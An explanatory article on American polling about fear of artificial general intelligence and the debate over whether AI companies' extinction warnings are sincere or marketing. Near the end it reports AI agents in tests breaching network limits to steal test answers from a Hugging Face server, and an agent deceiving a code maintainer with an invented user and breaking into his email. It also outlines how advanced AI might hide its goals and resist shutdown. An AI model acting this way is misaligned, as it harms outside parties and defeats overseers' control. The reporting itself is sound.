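# Why public fear of artificial general intelligence persists, and what AI companies' promotion has to do with it

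## What people fear about advanced AI, and what polls can show

Public fear of artificial general intelligence is the worry that computer systems at least as capable as people will take people's jobs, slip out of human control or even kill everyone. American pollsters have asked about it regularly since 2023, and between a sixth and three quarters of the public seems to share it, depending on the question. The reasons are disputed. Some critics hold that AI companies feed the fear themselves, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Others answer that the people who give the warnings believe them, and may be right. A third view is that company talk has little to do with it, and that people worry about AI much as they worry about layoffs or any unfamiliar technology. Opinion polls are the main evidence of how widespread the fear is and whether it has grown.

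### The terms, and what respondents have in mind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies and researchers define it differently, so two people can agree on what a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans, though surveys of experts often include the permanent loss of human control. Present harms are the damage that people attribute to AI already in use, such as fraud, bias, job loss, pollution and false information. Hype means public claims that overstate what a technology can do or how soon it will do it, which can frighten people as well as impress them.

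Pollsters use hardly any of this vocabulary. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, a Washington polling organisation, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with an interview podcast, that Pew asks about high-level attitudes and would not put a phrase like "algorithmic bias" to the general public. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) did ask about AGI in plain language. In October 2025, it asked 1,770 American adults whether AI will one day be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and 64% thought it likely.

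Most other poll questions are about AI in general, and a respondent who says that AI worries them may be thinking of superintelligence or of a scam call. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, shows some of this range. In June and July 2026, 69% of adults expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% expected harm to children's safety online, 58% to jobs and 51% to the accuracy of news. Of the 13 areas that the centre asked about during the year, only medical research drew more hope than worry. Neither extinction nor loss of control was among the 13, so the surveys can't show how those fears compare with the rest, but they do show how much worry about more immediate harms can go into an answer about AI in general.

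### The record since 2021

Pew Research Center has the longest yearly American polling series. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then 52%, 51%, 50% and 52% in the four surveys from 2023 to 2026. The "more excited" share fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

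So nearly all of the rise happened between two consecutive surveys. In those months, ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022, found a mass audience, and more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a pause in some AI development. We can't tell from the timing alone whether people were reacting to the product or to the warnings. Pew worded its 2021 question slightly differently, using the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explaining what they do, but this is unlikely to matter much, since the jump came after 2022.

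Pew's total has barely changed since 2023, but opposite shifts in two age groups roughly cancel out. Among adults under 30, who used to be the least worried group but no longer are, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%.

Gallup's series, by contrast, fell and then rose. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives 40% for "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The apparent trend therefore depends on the years compared, since fear would seem to be fading from the first two figures alone and surging from the last two. Under-30s again differ from the country as a whole. Their share answering "more harm" rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, so their views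 had begun to worsen while the country's overall were still improving.

Pew's plateau and Gallup's dip are compatible because the polls ask different questions. Pew asks how people feel about where AI is heading, while Gallup asks them to judge what it does. Someone can remain uneasy about AI while accepting that it hasn't done much damage yet. Still, the difference in results shows the risk of inferring a trend from one question. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field.

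Totals like these don't show whether individuals keep their opinions, but Annenberg's two survey waves do, because 1,241 people answered both. In February and March 2026, 42% of the sample expected AI's impact on the United States over the next decade to be negative. In June and July, 39% did, a difference well within sampling error. The survey could detect changes of opinion, since opposition to building new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months. On AI's impact, the correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else and 0 that the first answer was no guide to the second. This indicates that people have real attitudes about AI's impact, although their answers varied a good deal between waves.

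*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares these three polls with two others to see which results hold when the question changes. It includes only probability samples, in which pollsters select people at random instead of taking volunteers. The two additions are an Ipsos survey from October 2026 and a telephone poll from March, reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five polls, but the margin varies, as the four polls from before September 2026 show.

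| Poll (2026) | Question | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the United States over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |

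Roser highlights Pew's finding that more than five people are worried for each one who is excited. On Quinnipiac's question, which has no middle answer, the ratio is well under two to one. The questions differ in other ways too, but many people who choose "both equally" seem to lean hopeful when they have to pick a side. The finding that more Americans are worried than hopeful is about as secure as survey findings get, but the claim that hardly anyone is hopeful depends on offering a middle answer. Quinnipiac also asked about concern and excitement separately, and 80% were at least somewhat concerned while 35% were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both.

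The share of people who saw AI as harmful in Quinnipiac's polls rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup also recorded a rise in perceived harm, while Pew's measure of concern moved by two points. Over that year, people's judgement of harm changed more than their general unease.

All of this is about the United States, and people in much of the world feel differently. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India were often more optimistic than people in the United States or Britain. Any explanation based on what AI companies say has to account for this difference, since their statements also reach countries where people are apparently less pessimistic. Americans may simply hear more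 of those statements.

### "Concerned", "likely" and a place on the list

Questions about extinction produce a much wider spread of numbers than questions about AI in general. Dreksler and colleagues distinguish what people think about something from how they feel about it, and neither translates directly into what they do. Asking people how concerned they are that AI will end the human race measures a feeling, while asking how likely they think it is measures a belief. When people are asked to pick the likeliest causes of extinction from a list, they only have to compare the options, which they can do without any strong feeling or belief about AI.

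In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. It found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics objected that earlier questions had primed people by raising the prospect of AI overtaking human intelligence and by mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens. It moved the material about a pause in AI research later, dropped the question about machine intelligence, let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and asked about eight other possible causes alongside AI. It found 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, the same 46% total as in the first poll.

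The poll also asked about eight other ways humanity might end. Two thirds of respondents (66%) were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and as many about world war. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI. An alien invasion ranked last, at 25%. One respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine threats. It takes no effort to report concern in a poll, and the figure for aliens gives a rough idea of how many people will do so for almost any catastrophe a pollster names.

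Naming a cause of extinction also raised concern in YouGov's polling. Early in the second poll, before any cause had been mentioned, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction in general. More were concerned when later asked about extinction by AI, and far more when asked about extinction by nuclear weapons. Taken as estimates of danger, these answers are inconsistent, because extinction by AI cannot be more likely than extinction from any cause. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story feels more probable than the general outcome that includes it. Part of the 46% comes from the question itself suggesting how humanity might end.

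In the same poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, almost the same share as expressed concern about it. The share is much lower when people have to compare AI with other threats. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to choose up to three most likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% a meteor or asteroid and 16% robots or AI. Only seven weeks earlier, YouGov (2025) had found 43% at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and opinion had not collapsed in between. Most people who express that concern, then, would not put AI among the three most likely causes. Aliens fell from 25% in the concern question to 2% on the list, which suggests that making people choose removes a good deal of polite agreement, though it also removes sincere worries that rank fourth or lower.

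The highest "likely" figure comes from the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, in which 53% thought it likely that AI "will destroy humanity" at some point in the future. That question had no "not sure" option, so respondents who were unsure had to choose another answer. On other questions in the survey that offered the option, 13% chose it when judging AI's effect on humanity and 17% when judging its effect on their own lives. Yam has found similar shares at Pew, where "not sure" responses to some AI questions reach the high teens or low twenties.

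Other answers in that survey suggest that some respondents had not thought their predictions through. While 53% expected AI to destroy humanity, only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6% must have expected the first but not the second. Similarly, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans cannot control it, so at least 24% must have agreed with both. The two predictions can be reconciled, since AI could escape human control without being more intelligent than humans, but it is doubtful that a quarter of Americans had reasoned this way. More probably, people considered each prediction separately and agreed with whatever sounded plausible.

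Even more people agree when the question uses softer wording. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's August report on another YouGov survey, shows that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI "could someday" threaten the existence of the human race. Nearly anyone who doesn't think the idea absurd can agree to "could someday". In a similarly worded Quinnipiac question from September 2026, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival".

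That last poll has a better sample than the others. YouGov recruits from a panel that anyone may join, and Roser excludes such opt-in polls from his comparison. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth; when Pew put the question to a random sample, 3% did. Careless or mischievous answers inflate extreme opinions most, and the end of the world is an extreme subject, so YouGov's exact percentages deserve less trust than Pew's. The differences between YouGov's own formats are more reliable, because the same kind of respondent answered all of them. Quinnipiac's telephone poll shows that people outside opt-in panels also worry about survival.

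Concern about extinction is distinct from general dislike of AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. General attitudes show the opposite pattern. In Annenberg's latest wave, 54% of non-users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Age may partly explain why users worried more about extinction, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to worry about it in 2023. Even so, many of the people who worried about extinction must have used AI tools.

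### How firmly people hold the fear

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when nobody prompts them, and pollsters usually measure it by asking voters to name the issues that matter most. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll by The Argument, an American political magazine, that measured both salience and belief in extinction. The poll surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. 25% held the belief but did not list AI in their top two.

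If 27% of voters think extinction is likely and 25% think so without ranking AI among their top two issues, then about 2% do both, or some 60 of the 3,008 people polled. That is roughly one in 14 of the voters who think extinction likely. Another 4% of all voters rank AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, which is about one in 18 of the remaining 73%. Rounding makes both fractions uncertain, and the true gap could be somewhat wider or could even run the other way. But on these numbers, voters who think AI will probably kill everyone are hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue.

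The headline's "don't care" is too strong. Respondents could choose only two issues, and a voter who can't pay the rent may sensibly choose prices and wages, whatever they think will happen in the long run. Voters who think extinction is likely may not expect it soon, and some may see nothing a politician could do about it. The poll does rule out the idea that a quarter of the electorate is living in dread, because people in dread of something tend to mention it.

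Reported belief is also lower here. The 27% is about half of what Yahoo/YouGov recorded seven months earlier with a question that also asked what was likely. Over roughly that period, other polls of general opinion either held steady or turned against AI, so it is unlikely that half of the people who expected extinction changed their minds. More of the gap must come from differences in the samples, wording and answer options. If changing the questionnaire can halve the number of people who report a belief, many of them did not hold it very firmly.

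Yam's description of AI as not "very front of mind" for the general public is consistent with all this, as is a survey of voters covered by Gizmodo, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained importance faster than any other. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they gave little indication of how badly Republicans would suffer for it until the Supreme Court had actually ended it. The Argument's own data offer slight evidence of the same pattern. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two with the most exposure to AI so far. Annenberg's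 twelve-point swing against data centres is better evidence, since it took only four months, in largely the same group of people, and concerned something that might be built nearby.

Fear of extinction persists mainly in the sense that the overall share of Americans who report it has stayed about the same. YouGov found that 46% were concerned in April 2023, 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025. The margin of error on a poll of that size is about four points, so the last rise is only just larger than chance could produce, and all three results are roughly two in five. When YouGov asks about "a technology" ending the human race without saying which one, 41% are concerned, so some of this worry may have existed before people attached it to AI.

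Even so, the mix of people who are concerned has changed. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put those figures at 61% and 44% by September 2026. Concern among conservatives barely changed through three and a half years of new products and warnings. Something that reached the whole country at once, as ChatGPT did in 2023, could explain why concern rose among Americans of every age that year, but it could not by itself explain why the growth since then has come from liberals and the young.

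## The view that warnings of catastrophe are a sales pitch

One explanation for why public fear of AGI has lasted since 2023 is that AI companies keep encouraging it. Many critics think they do this because a product that could end the world sounds powerful, and often call the practice "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in 2021 and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, was about critics of technology, and Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later applied the idea to AGI.

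### Criti-hype

The writer Cory Doctorow illustrates this view with online advertising in his April 2022 Pluralistic article *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*. Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium because they claim that machine learning lets them steer what people buy. A critic who accuses them of brainwashing the public accepts that they have this power and objects only to its use. Doctorow's example was Barack Obama, who had just blamed "the algorithm" for conspiracy theories in a speech at Stanford. Doctorow wrote that Google could add this accusation to its sales literature.

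This counts as criti-hype, though, only if the advertising works less well than the companies say; otherwise Obama was right. Doctorow therefore also offers evidence that the advertising works poorly. Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no drop in sales. Facebook experimented on 61 million users to see whether it could get them to vote, and by Doctorow's account it persuaded about 280,000, fewer than one in 200. Likewise, anyone who describes a warning about AI as criti-hype is assuming that the technology can't do what the warning describes, and still has to show that it can't.

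Overrating a technology can lead to bad rules. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers claim, gives the example of emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which assumes that the software works. Campaigners then shifted the debate to the harm it was already doing. An employer who rejects job applicants because of a faulty emotion reading harms them in a way that a rule against mass manipulation would not cover.

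Critics who apply the term "criti-hype" to extinction risk are usually thinking of people who build AI, who have issued many of the best-known warnings about it. Obama, by contrast, had no advertising to sell. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) defines criti-hype as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech", which makes the speaker's motive part of the charge.

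Much of the recent writing responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and posted his reasons on September 8, 2026. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what their makers intend, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Sceptical replies, mostly opinion pieces, appeared within days. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) had noted that hardly any scholarly publications argue systematically against the extinction warnings, so the case against them rests mainly on essays and interviews.

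### Danger as a sign of power

A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so investors pay far more for a company they expect to grow than for one that has stopped growing. Salon (2026) published an argument that technology companies exaggerate for this reason, since a company that has filled its market must promise a new one to keep its share price from falling. Start-ups have a similar problem from the beginning. Bareis points out in *Ask Me Anything! How ChatGPT Got Hyped Into Being* that their early finances are usually precarious and that they need a vision of upheaval to attract venture capital.

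A warning that AI could cause human extinction implies that the technology is extraordinarily capable. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, writes in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, reasoning that anything able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot!" The writer Richard Seymour makes the same charge against the largest companies in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). According to the essay's summary, insiders who warn of extinction mean that "their own work is maximally important and demands unprecedented investment".

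The audience for these warnings includes businesses and politicians as well as investors. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that talk of extinction makes businesses afraid of being left behind if they don't adopt AI. It also gives American politicians a reason to spend money and avoid strict rules, so that China doesn't get there first.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the same university, rejects the premise that any such power exists. She told the BBC that the warnings belong to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the term, Bender (2026) argues that it does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, now or in the near future. If she is right, people who say that "AI" may take over are attributing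 to a mix of different products a single growing power that none of them has.

There is little evidence that talk of danger raises a company's value. Seymour (2026) wrote in *The extinction pitch*, a reprint of the Jacobin essay, that AI companies' apocalyptic claims "haven't hurt their market valuations", citing internal reports that Anthropic is worth $965 billion. This shows that investors will pay a great deal for a company whose staff talk about extinction, but not that they pay more because of the talk, since Anthropic also has a popular product.

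For the sales pitch to work, investors must also believe only part of the warning. They have to believe that the technology could kill everyone but not expect it to, since they would not live to profit from their shares. They must also doubt that governments will shut the company down to prevent the catastrophe. Perhaps many investors do think this way, but that needs to be checked.

### Free publicity

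Frightening predictions also attract reporters. The Batch describes fear-mongering as an "inexpensive way to get people talking about you or your company". Paris Marx, a Canadian critic who hosts a podcast on the technology industry, argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI "generate press" and impress investors. Jones says other companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the coverage. He blames journalists for much of this coverage, because they repeat round figures like Hubinger's 10% and seldom ask where the figures came from.

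Coxon's case suggests that such publicity needs no planning. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, writing in his newsletter Interconnects, attributes the reaction to the fact that "fear sells" and is the simplest story to tell. He also thinks Coxon had no idea what was coming. Researchers had resigned over safety before, and Lambert attributes the different reaction this time to the mood at the time, which a publicity department could hardly have counted on.

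Bareis comes closest to a systematic study, covering company websites for popular chatbots, public statements by prominent people and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. One of the four recurring themes is a choice between apocalypse and a technological promised land. Bareis finds that the excitement peaked in March 2023 with the open letter asking for a pause. The letter drew attention to the chatbots and away from questions about who owns the models and data.

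The study shows that alarm and promotion often appear together, but not how much coverage the alarm added. Bareis read the material for themes and acknowledges not having looked at investment figures. Treating everyone who predicts disaster as a promoter assumes the conclusion. Bareis's list of prominent people also includes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Toby Ord, a philosopher, neither of whom was selling a chatbot.

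### Advising governments and burdening rivals

Governments that take a danger seriously look for people who understand it, and the people who build the most advanced AI systems are obvious candidates. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the European research group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies exploited this by presenting themselves as the only people able to control what they had made.

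Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. When the European Commission discussed the risks of AI in 2021, it listed documented problems and did not mention the collapse of society. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put extinction by AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the statement's words in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The order of events fits his account, though ordinary lobbying could have produced the same result.

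Ng expects alarm to have nearly the opposite effect. He writes that companies training large models have pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including those that release their models for anyone to download. This would be regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. A large company can pay lawyers and safety testers more easily than a small one, so a costly rule may protect the large company. Jones says the public has come to suspect regulatory capture whenever AI companies ask for regulation.

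The two accounts can both be true, since a company might want voluntary promises for itself and strict rules for its rivals. But if light rules and heavy rules both confirm the theory, it predicts very little. California's SB 1047 is a better test because it would have imposed safety testing and legal liability on the developers of the largest models. Ng said a prominent supporter of the bill had a conflict of interest. But according to Bareis, the Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, large technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

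That fits poorly with the idea that the biggest companies wanted alarm to produce strict laws. It is more consistent with Calo's observation, made a year earlier, that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the extinction statement and also warned the European Union that his company would leave if its rules became too burdensome. This evidence suggests that a large company could gain from appearing worried as long as the worry did not lead to binding rules.

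### Drawing attention away from present harms

Bender also complains that the companies use the warnings to distract people, telling them to "look over here" while damaging the environment and exploiting workers. Marx considers the companies' environmental damage a greater threat than a rogue machine.

Kayser-Bril compares this with how tobacco companies behaved after 1953, when their executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research, which made a present danger look uncertain. He argues that AI executives instead make present dangers look small by emphasizing an uncertain future one. He knows of no precedent for this. Even the nuclear industry, which has had real catastrophes, always played down the risk.

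According to Calo, a company might prefer to focus on the distant danger because addressing it costs far less. Correcting biased systems or using less energy takes staff and money, and shareholders dislike paying for it. He predicted in 2023 that efforts to reduce the risk of extinction would consist of vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. He accepts that people could in theory attend to both kinds of harm, but thinks money and attention are limited in practice.

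Branko Marcetic objects that hype adds to present harms as well as hiding them. His Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and makes people who don't know the technology more willing to accept its mistakes.

Extinction warnings seem more likely to distract officials than the public from AI's other harms. A parliament has limited time to debate AI, so debating extinction leaves less time for issues such as hiring software. The public has no such schedule. In the Annenberg survey from the summer of 2026, after more than three years of extinction warnings, most American adults still expected AI to harm privacy and jobs. The survey can't show what people would have said without the warnings, so researchers have turned to survey experiments.

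### Whether the executives believe it

In the strong version of this view, executives do not believe their own warnings. The computer scientist Cal Newport gives the best-known argument for suspecting this. In *Dear AI Companies*, a summary of his *New York Times* article, he calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine the Ford Motor Company saying in a glossy report that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist. Newport thinks Anthropic did much the same with a report on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control.

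He argues that if the companies believe their products may wreck the economy or kill everyone, the only moral course is to stop at once and use all their resources to stop the other laboratories. If they don't believe it, he says, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders. He asks them to behave like ordinary companies by explaining what their products are good for and promising not to cause a catastrophe.

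The comparison with Ford is inexact. A truck that catches fire is a worse truck, and reading the report would not make anyone keener to buy it. An AI system that outwits its makers is dangerous because of an ability that customers would pay for in a safer form. Newport's example shows how strange the warnings are, but it also shows why they might help sell AI.

The dilemma is a moral argument, and it proves insincerity only if people who believe in the danger would stop. Several critics think the companies' conduct shows that they are insincere. Kayser-Bril observes that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 paused, and suspects that the letter had another purpose. But Seymour, also a critic of the companies, describes how someone could believe in the danger and carry on. They could reason that if conscientious people don't build the technology with safeguards, others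 will build it without them. This may be a poor argument, and it is certainly convenient for anyone who wants to run an AI company. But people can sincerely hold arguments that suit them, so continuing to build doesn't show that the builders are lying.

They could also be indifferent to whether they are right. Bareis takes this idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshitters from liars. Liars know the truth and hide it, while bullshitters aren't interested in it. Bareis writes that people who drive hype "do not care about categories of truth or lie". They would drop a prediction when it stopped attracting attention, regardless of the evidence.

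Few of the critics allege outright deceit. Kayser-Bril comes closest when he writes of "duplicity", but he thinks it more likely that executives noticed what worked than that they met in secret and agreed on a plan. Newport leaves both sides of his dilemma open. Ng says it is hard to guess any particular person's motives. Even Seymour, despite his forceful title, doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say.

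Most of them are therefore closer to the weaker version, which Serazio (2026) sets out most clearly in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College who has also studied AI companies' television commercials, starts from Coxon's insistence that his warning was no marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a warning can be true and still work as advertising. He argues that the enormous sums spent on AI will pay off only if people use it in nearly every part of their working and private lives, which they will do only if they think it is good enough. A machine that could wipe out civilisation, he writes, can surely handle some work emails, so the warnings help sell AI, "intentional or not".

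Calo had made a similar case three years earlier. He knew many of the people who signed the extinction statement, considered some of them friends, and thought that most were genuinely worried. He still concluded that "doomsaying is great marketing".

Ng describes how people's belief in the dangers of AI might grow along with the rewards for warning about them. Someone receives attention or praise for a mild warning, so they make a stronger one next. After a few rounds, they find it hard to back down because they want to be consistent with their earlier statements. In this account, the public hears more alarm than the evidence alone would have produced, even though nobody lies.

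The weaker version is easier to believe than the strong one, partly because the words "intentional or not" mean that no evidence about motives could count against it. It could still be wrong about customers, who may be put off by warnings that a product could kill them. Even if the warnings do increase sales, the danger could be real, just as an insurer's flood warnings can sell policies and also be accurate.

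### What each version predicts

Although the two versions describe the same public statements, they lead us to expect different things around them.

| | Strong version: executives don't believe the warnings | Weaker version: sincere warnings also sell |
|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Mostly people with money at stake, who stop when they no longer have it | Also academics and former employees with nothing to sell |
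| When they warn | Before funding rounds, share listings and votes on new laws | After incidents and new research, and before there was much to sell |
| What they say in private | Calmer than what they say in public | Much the same as in public |
| Who profits | Chiefly the companies that warn | AI companies generally, including those that reassure people |
| What outside checks find | Claims are regularly inflated, and companies avoid checks | Some claims hold up and others fail |

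The strong version of this view has trouble explaining Coxon, who gave up his job before issuing his warning. The age of the idea is also a problem for it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". But Seymour traces the theory to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and notes that such fears were part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The industry may have spread the story without inventing it, though the industry and Bostrom's work were not always clearly separate. Bareis shows that Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, also helped fund Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

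The timing of warnings is hard to use as evidence. Serazio reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are considering trillion-dollar share listings, so almost any warning from either company in late 2026 comes shortly before a possible listing. Timing would support the strong version of this view only if warnings became more frequent or more dramatic as a listing approached than they were when the companies had less to gain.

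Looking at who profits would be a better way to tell the versions apart. If a warning about AI in general makes all AI look powerful, competitors who say nothing share the benefit, while the company that gave the warning bears the bad publicity alone. A cynical executive would have little reason to give such a warning. The strong version therefore needs some advantage that goes only to those who warn, such as a reputation for being the responsible company. Ng describes this as playing the saviour, where a company contrasts its own safe product with everyone else's dangerous ones.

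Critics mostly cite the industry's record as evidence that its warnings are wrong. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Jones recalls that Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and that Mark Zuckerberg promised people would soon work and shop in a virtual world. These examples are good reasons to distrust technology executives' forecasts, but they show that executives oversell benefits and don't show whether they invent dangers. Nobody can yet check a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and even if the figure were exactly right, extinction would probably not happen in that time.

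Claims about what a system can already do are easier to check, and outsiders have examined several, including those about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos, two models whose makers initially restricted access on safety grounds. Seymour tries to check one himself, using an incident from July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported that someone had broken into its internal datasets. OpenAI then admitted that its own models had done it during a test of their hacking skills, for which it had relaxed their usual restraints. The models worked out that a Hugging Face server held the test answers, got around limits on their network access and broke in.

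Seymour, quoting Newport, says that nothing went rogue, because OpenAI had built the system to hack and it did. He also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that proponents of extinction theories mistake a regular pattern in its output for an inner purpose. But a thermostat heats a room without having goals, and Hugging Face lost control of its data whether or not the models had any. Seymour may be right to blame OpenAI's carelessness and to reject the word "rogue". Even on his account, though, the models could break into another company's server, so in this case their ability, at least, was not hype.

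## The view that the warnings are sincere and the danger is real

People who believe the warnings see the Hugging Face break-in as a small, early case of what they have been predicting. They think the public is afraid because well-informed people keep saying there is something to fear, and because those people are right. A warning can be sincere and still be wrong, and most of the evidence in this dispute is about whether the warnings are sincere.

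### Why they expect danger

Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, but a system can learn to score well without acquiring the goals its developers intended. If it became far more capable than they are, it could hide this mismatch and resist correction, since being switched off would interfere with almost any goal. Nobody yet knows a reliable way to keep such a system under control.

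Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compares people trying to control superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he said this in Toronto in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series of public talks he hosts. He told the audience that for most of his career he had assumed smarter neural networks would be a good thing. He now expects superintelligence sooner than he used to, and says nobody can yet make sure that people would stay in charge of it.

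That year's lecturer, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, described something that had already happened. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, because this would help it finish its task. When the code's maintainer got in its way, the agent covered its tracks and invented a second user to argue that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. The agent didn't need ill will to do any of this, because deception made its task easier. But people did find out, so the case is better evidence that AI systems will deceive people than that people can't catch them.

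In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that people might not be able to simply switch off a dangerous system, because it could recruit human allies and turn people with different aims against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing AI.

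A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, compares the situation in AI with the first nuclear test. Physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, so they calculated the odds, found them extremely small and went ahead. The commentary argues that AI scientists cannot offer the same reassurance. But they also have no calculation showing that disaster is likely. The physicists could work from known equations, whereas the case for danger from superintelligence rests on general reasoning and on the behaviour of much weaker systems.

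### Fears older than the companies

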